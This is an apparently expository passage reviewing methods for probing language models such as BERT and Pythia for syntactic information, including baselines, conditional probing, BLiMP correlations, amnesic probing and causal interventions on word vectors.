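In an early test, Shi and colleagues predicted voice from a sentence vector with 92.8% accuracy, where a constant answer scores 82.8%. Liu and colleagues predicted links from BERT-large's word pairs with 89.6% accuracy, where a constant answer scores 50%. The link probe was less accurate but eliminated more of the errors that a constant answer makes, 79% compared with 58% for the voice probe.

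Correcting for chance isn't enough, because the amount of data also changes with the unit. A thousand sentences as long as the running example provide 1,000 training examples for a sentence probe, 6,000 for a word probe and 15,000 for a pair probe. Shi and colleagues had nearly ten times as many examples for parts of speech as for voice. The label set also matters, because choosing among 45 parts of speech is a different problem from choosing between active and passive. A pair also gives the probe twice as many numbers as an average does, so the probe has more weights to fit.

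A fair comparison would therefore use the same model, layer, sentences and target for every unit. Each sentence should contribute one labelled example, whatever the unit, and researchers should match the probes in type and size. For example, they could predict the number of the subject in a balanced set of sentences like these:

> The dog near the cats barked.
>
> The cats near the dog barked.

Guessing scores 50% for every unit. The lexical baselines still differ:

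| Input | Best score with static vectors | What a higher score with contextual vectors would show |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six words | 50% | The average reflects which noun is the subject |
| "barked" | 50% | The verb's vector reflects the subject's number |
| The subject noun | About 100% | Nothing, as there is no room for a higher score |
| The subject noun and "barked" | About 100% | Nothing, for the same reason |

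A score of 95% would thus be good evidence of syntax for the average or the verb, but no evidence of it for the noun. Researchers need a separate baseline for each unit, and a target that leaves room to improve on that baseline.

Subtracting the baseline can also mislead. A contextual vector may have lost some of what the static vector shows while gaining something new, and the difference between the two scores mixes the loss with the gain. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe the static vector B in both conditions, once joined to the contextual vector R and once to a vector of zeros:

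`gain = score(B, R) − score(B, 0)`

Hewitt and colleagues measured part-of-speech information in ELMo. When they subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's score, the usual method, the information fell from 0.20 bits at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 2. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was thus a loss of information that the static vectors already contained.

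The same method could compare a word pair with one of its words. If the one-word probe takes the vector for "dog" joined to a vector of zeros, it has as many weights as the probe that takes the vectors for both "dog" and "barks", so any difference in their results comes from the second word's vector.

The units would still differ in how much syntactic information the researcher supplies. To give the probe the subject's vector, the researcher has to find the subject first, which is part of the syntax being tested. Averaging the word vectors doesn't involve this step. Miaschi and Dell'Orletta avoided the problem by choosing words by position, such as the last token of every sentence, which requires no parse.

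## Whether the model uses what the probe recovers

Even a fair comparison of units shows only where a property is easiest to read, and a model can contain information that it never uses. Suppose the next layer uses a word's vector h only through the product W·h, where W is a matrix of learned weights. If a property lies along the direction v, adding v to h changes the product by W·v. When W·v is zero, the layer's output is the same with or without the property, even if a probe can read it easily.

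The literature contains signs of such a gap. Graichen and colleagues found that the success of probing studies, 85% overall, didn't differ clearly between grammatical phenomena. But the models' median score on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, was over 85% for every kind of agreement and under 75% for quantifiers and for binding (which noun a word like "himself" can refer to). If success in probing reflected how well models handle a phenomenon, it should have varied in the same way.

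That comparison is rough. The review coded each probing study only as a success, a mixed result or a failure, and so many succeeded that there was little room for differences. The literature is also lopsided, since 69% of the articles tested only English and BERT accounted for 30% of the results. A more direct test would compare probe scores with behaviour in the same models.

### Thirty-two models on BLiMP

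Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, ran such a test on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one of them, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1, process text from left to right.

They measured behaviour with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs made from templates. The sets cover 13 phenomena in their count. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, as in this pair made from the running example:

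`log P(The dog near the cats barks.) > log P(The dog near the cats bark.)`

For a left-to-right model, the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For models like BERT, researchers hide one token at a time and add up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens. Random guessing gives a score of 50%. The test uses no probe or parse trees.

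Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntactic probes on each model, all of which compare pairs of word vectors. The structural probe predicts tree distances. The orthogonal structural probe does the same with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension. The head-word probe uses the distances between a word and all the others to choose its head. They trained the probes on the Penn Treebank, chose the best layer, and applied the probes to the grammatical sentence of each BLiMP pair. Then they fitted a line through the 32 models:

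`BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (probe score) + error`

A model with better vectors might do better on both measures for reasons that have nothing to do with syntax. They therefore added a control probe, which takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their static GloVe vectors. These are the results for the whole benchmark:

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p | Adjusted R² |
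|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The structural probe's score accounts for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (adjusted R²), and a relationship that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The only significant result comes from a control probe.

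Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy doesn't predict performance on BLiMP, but 32 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The structural probe's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they aren't independent cases. The study does show that UUAS is a poor substitute for testing behaviour, since even a correlation of 0.57 would leave two thirds of the variation unexplained.

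Among the 13 phenomena, only accuracy on anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", was significantly related to a syntactic probe's scores. Adjusted R² was 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal probe, but 0.005 for the head-word probe. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the control probe, which was not trained on syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (0.299). With so many tests, one or two correlations this strong may be due to chance. The control probe did not predict accuracy on anaphor agreement, so the general quality of the vectors does not obviously explain the result. But it would be odd if tree scores mattered for "themselves" and not for subject-verb agreement, where the structural probe's adjusted R² was 0.007.

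### The one link that matters

A model could have most of a tree wrong and still use the link it needs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at single links in four difficult sets of pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions. One of their examples is:

> The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.

A model has to identify "prints" as the subject to choose correctly between "aggravate" and "aggravates". For each sentence, the researchers checked whether the structural probe found the link between subject and verb, such as "prints" and "aggravate", and whether the model scored the grammatical version higher. In three of the four sets of sentences, the two outcomes matched for only 40% to 60% of the sentences in most models.

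Some matches occur by chance. If the probe is right for a share a of the sentences and the model for a share b, and the two have nothing to do with each other, the expected match is

`a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)`

If the model is right 70% of the time and the probe 60%, and their successes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in 54% of cases. A match of 40% to 60% is therefore about what unrelated successes would produce at middling accuracies. A higher match would not have proved a connection either, because two unrelated measures that are each right 90% of the time match in 82% of cases. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy on sentences where the probe finds the link with its accuracy on the rest.

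Agarwal and colleagues ran a related test on whole trees. For each model, they compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model got right with that of sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose UUAS was significantly higher for the pairs they got right.

### What the study's checks leave open

The connection is also mostly absent when tested by phenomenon, by link and by sentence. This largely answers the objection that a single score per model is too coarse to show it.

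Probes trained on a treebank don't test whether its links are the ones the model uses. Kulmizev and Nivre warn that a good score on one treebank doesn't establish that its trees are the structures a model encodes. For example, in "The dogs have barked", the verb that agrees with "dogs" is "have", but Universal Dependencies links "dogs" to "barked". Agarwal and colleagues had to leave out such sentences, which reduced one of the agreement sets from 1,000 pairs to 236 and the other to 345. In most of the original pairs, then, the annotation didn't link the two words that agree, though a scheme that makes auxiliary verbs the heads of their phrases would.

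The study also leaves open whether the models encode links in some other form. All three syntactic probes transform the vectors linearly and then measure distances. A model that encoded a link as a match between two vectors, as attention does, could use it without bringing the words closer together. The probe may also miss links that the model does encode. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes do badly when other nouns intervene, and the agreement sets were built to include such nouns. The match rate doesn't separate these cases from the more informative ones, in which the probe finds the link but the model still scores the wrong verb higher.

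The pair probe also reads the verb's vector, which a left-to-right model computes too late to affect its choice of verb form. Such a model assigns probabilities to "aggravate" and "aggravates" at the word "vase", before it reaches the verb. A single word would be a better unit than a pair here, because a probe could predict the subject's number from the vector of "vase", where the model assigns those probabilities.

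### What a researcher can change

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers must change the model's internal vectors and observe what happens to its output. Agarwal and colleagues made no such intervention, and Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of studies include one.

The three units differ in whether the model itself uses them, though this doesn't matter for probing. A Transformer never computes the average that researchers use as a sentence vector, so changing the average changes nothing in the model. Researchers would have to change the word vectors that are averaged, and many different changes give the same average but may affect the model quite differently. A sentence vector is part of the model's computation only if a later component takes it as input, as in the translation networks of Shi and colleagues, which produced the whole translation from one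 final state.

A joined pair of vectors is also built only by the researcher, although attention compares two words at a time. Interventions on Transformers therefore usually alter word vectors, even if the probe that guides them takes pairs as input.

### Removing a property from word vectors

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's word vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed the directions it relied on, using the same projection that Acevedo and colleagues applied to sentence vectors. They repeated this until a new classifier did at most one point better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

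The table shows last-layer results in per cent. The words BERT had to predict were in its input, so it predicted about 94% of them correctly before anything was removed.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link to the head | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
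| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can detect from a word's vector whether the word starts or ends a phrase, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across these properties and a sixth, named entities, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six is a very small sample. The result for phrases also covers only the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7, so BERT may use them before the last layer.

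The drop to 7.1% is weaker evidence that BERT relies on link types than it appears, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and with them nearly all other information. In the version with hidden words, which is closer to BERT's training task, accuracy was 4.7% whether the procedure removed link types or random directions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction between the average vector of the words with that label and the average vector of the other words. LEACE also removes few directions, and provably leaves no linear information about the property. For link types, the two methods each removed 41 directions, while the original method now needed 779 projections.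 The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the result of the matching random removal in brackets. Accuracy before removal was again 94.1%.

| Property removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link to the head | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

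With the original method, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing link types or fine-grained parts of speech, so those two results are not evidence that the model uses either property. With the newer methods, removing link types lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, while removing random directions barely changes it. BERT's last layer seems to use this information, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

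Some of the remaining loss may be due to related properties. Nearly every word with the link type "determiner" is also a determiner by part of speech, so removing one property removes much of the other. Elazar and colleagues found that part-of-speech information matters mainly for function words. When they removed broad part-of-speech information from the vectors of hidden words, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Part of speech narrows the candidates far more for a determiner than for a noun, because there are few determiners and thousands of nouns.

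At the last layer, BERT predicts each word from that word's vector alone, so removing a property from the vector directly tests whether the prediction depends on it. Removing a property at an earlier layer doesn't remove it from the model, because a word's vector can regain it in later layers. When the researchers removed information about broad parts of speech from the vectors of visible words in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

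### Editing the tree

Removal shows whether a model needs a property, but not whether it would respond correctly to a different value. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited BERT's vectors so that a probe would read a different tree from them. They used ambiguous sentences such as this one:

> The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling.

With "was", only the dog is falling. With "were", the woman sees both of them fall. The researchers took the vectors z from one layer of BERT-large and adjusted them in small steps that reduced the error L of a trained probe for one of the two trees:

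`z ← z − η·∇L(probe(z), tree)`

Here η is the step size, and the probe stays fixed. They then passed the edited vectors through the remaining layers and recorded BERT's predictions for the gap. The tree-distance probe takes word pairs as input, but the edit can change every word vector in the sentence.

Plural verbs became more likely when the edit favoured the tree with "were", for example at any layer from 6 to 14. Edits towards the two trees had different effects on the same sentence, so the result isn't just damage from changing the vectors. Edits using distance probes also worked on a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the tree determines whether an adverb or a new subject fits the gap. A three-layer distance probe had larger effects than the linear one, which supports the objection that linear probes may miss part of what a model uses.

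Edits guided by a depth probe, which reads one word vector at a time, had no consistent effect. This may have to do with what depth expresses. Under Universal Dependencies, the two readings differ as follows:

| | With "was" | With "were" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "boy" to "falling" | 2 | 1 |
| Distance from "dog" to "falling" | 1 | 2 |
| Depth of "boy" | 1 | 2 |
| Depth of "dog" | 2 | 3 |

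The distances show which noun is directly linked to the verb. The depths only move both nouns down by one link, which is much less informative about whether the verb should be singular or plural. The failure is therefore not evidence that BERT makes little use of single word vectors.

Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT model that had been further trained on question answering. They gave it sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" followed by "Who had the telescope?" The probes recovered trees well from this model's vectors, and the edits changed those trees as intended, but the answers hardly changed. The model may have answered without using the tree, or it may use a representation of syntax that the edits didn't affect.

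### Changing one word in newer models

More recent interventions replace part of a vector with material from another sentence. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* alters only the main verb's vector. In a question like "What did she expect him to eat?", Chen and Chin replaced the early-layer vector of "expect" with that of a verb like "think" from another question, and let the model compute the rest. They then used a structural probe to measure the distances from "what" to "him" and from "him" to "eat".

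They predicted that the first distance would grow and the second shrink, and that the opposite swap would reverse both changes. All four changes went the predicted way in 8 of 13 models. The changes were typically 0.2 to 0.6, compared with distances of around 2 to 3. Swapping in a verb of the same kind had no consistent effect. Because the text stays the same, "he" versus "him" and the extra "to" can't explain the result, though they might have explained their earlier comparison of questions. However, they counted the largest significant change in a band of neighbouring layers, which is a lenient criterion. They also measured the effect with a probe, so the experiment shows that the verb's vector influences how the model represents other words, but not whether the model's predictions depend on this.

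Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did measure predictions. They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and pairs of sentence beginnings like these:

> I know who the man liked
>
> I know that the man liked

The first can end there, because "who" is already the object of "liked". The second still needs an object, such as "him". The researchers took the vector b of one word in the second sentence, for example "man", and the vector s of the same word in the first. They replaced b's component along one learned direction a, of length 1, with that of s:

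`b + (s·a − b·a) a`

The rest of b stays the same. The direction a was trained to make the model continue the second sentence as if it were the first, so we would expect it to work on sentences like those in training. Directions learned from some constructions also worked on others, such as "It was the boy that the man liked", which is better evidence. These directions had significantly less effect on two controls, one of which was subject–verb agreement.

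Here a change to one word vector alters a prediction that depends on the relation between two other words. The vector at "man" helps to determine whether "liked" will need an object before the model reaches "liked". A probe on the pair "who" and "liked" could detect their link only once the model had reached "liked". The direction isn't purely syntactic, though, since it transferred better between sentences that were both about people or both about things. A direction learned from single clauses also lost much of its effect at the first verb of a two-clause sentence.

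*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar evidence from a more recent model, finding that the effects of interventions on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, depended at least partly on sentence structure and not only on word order.
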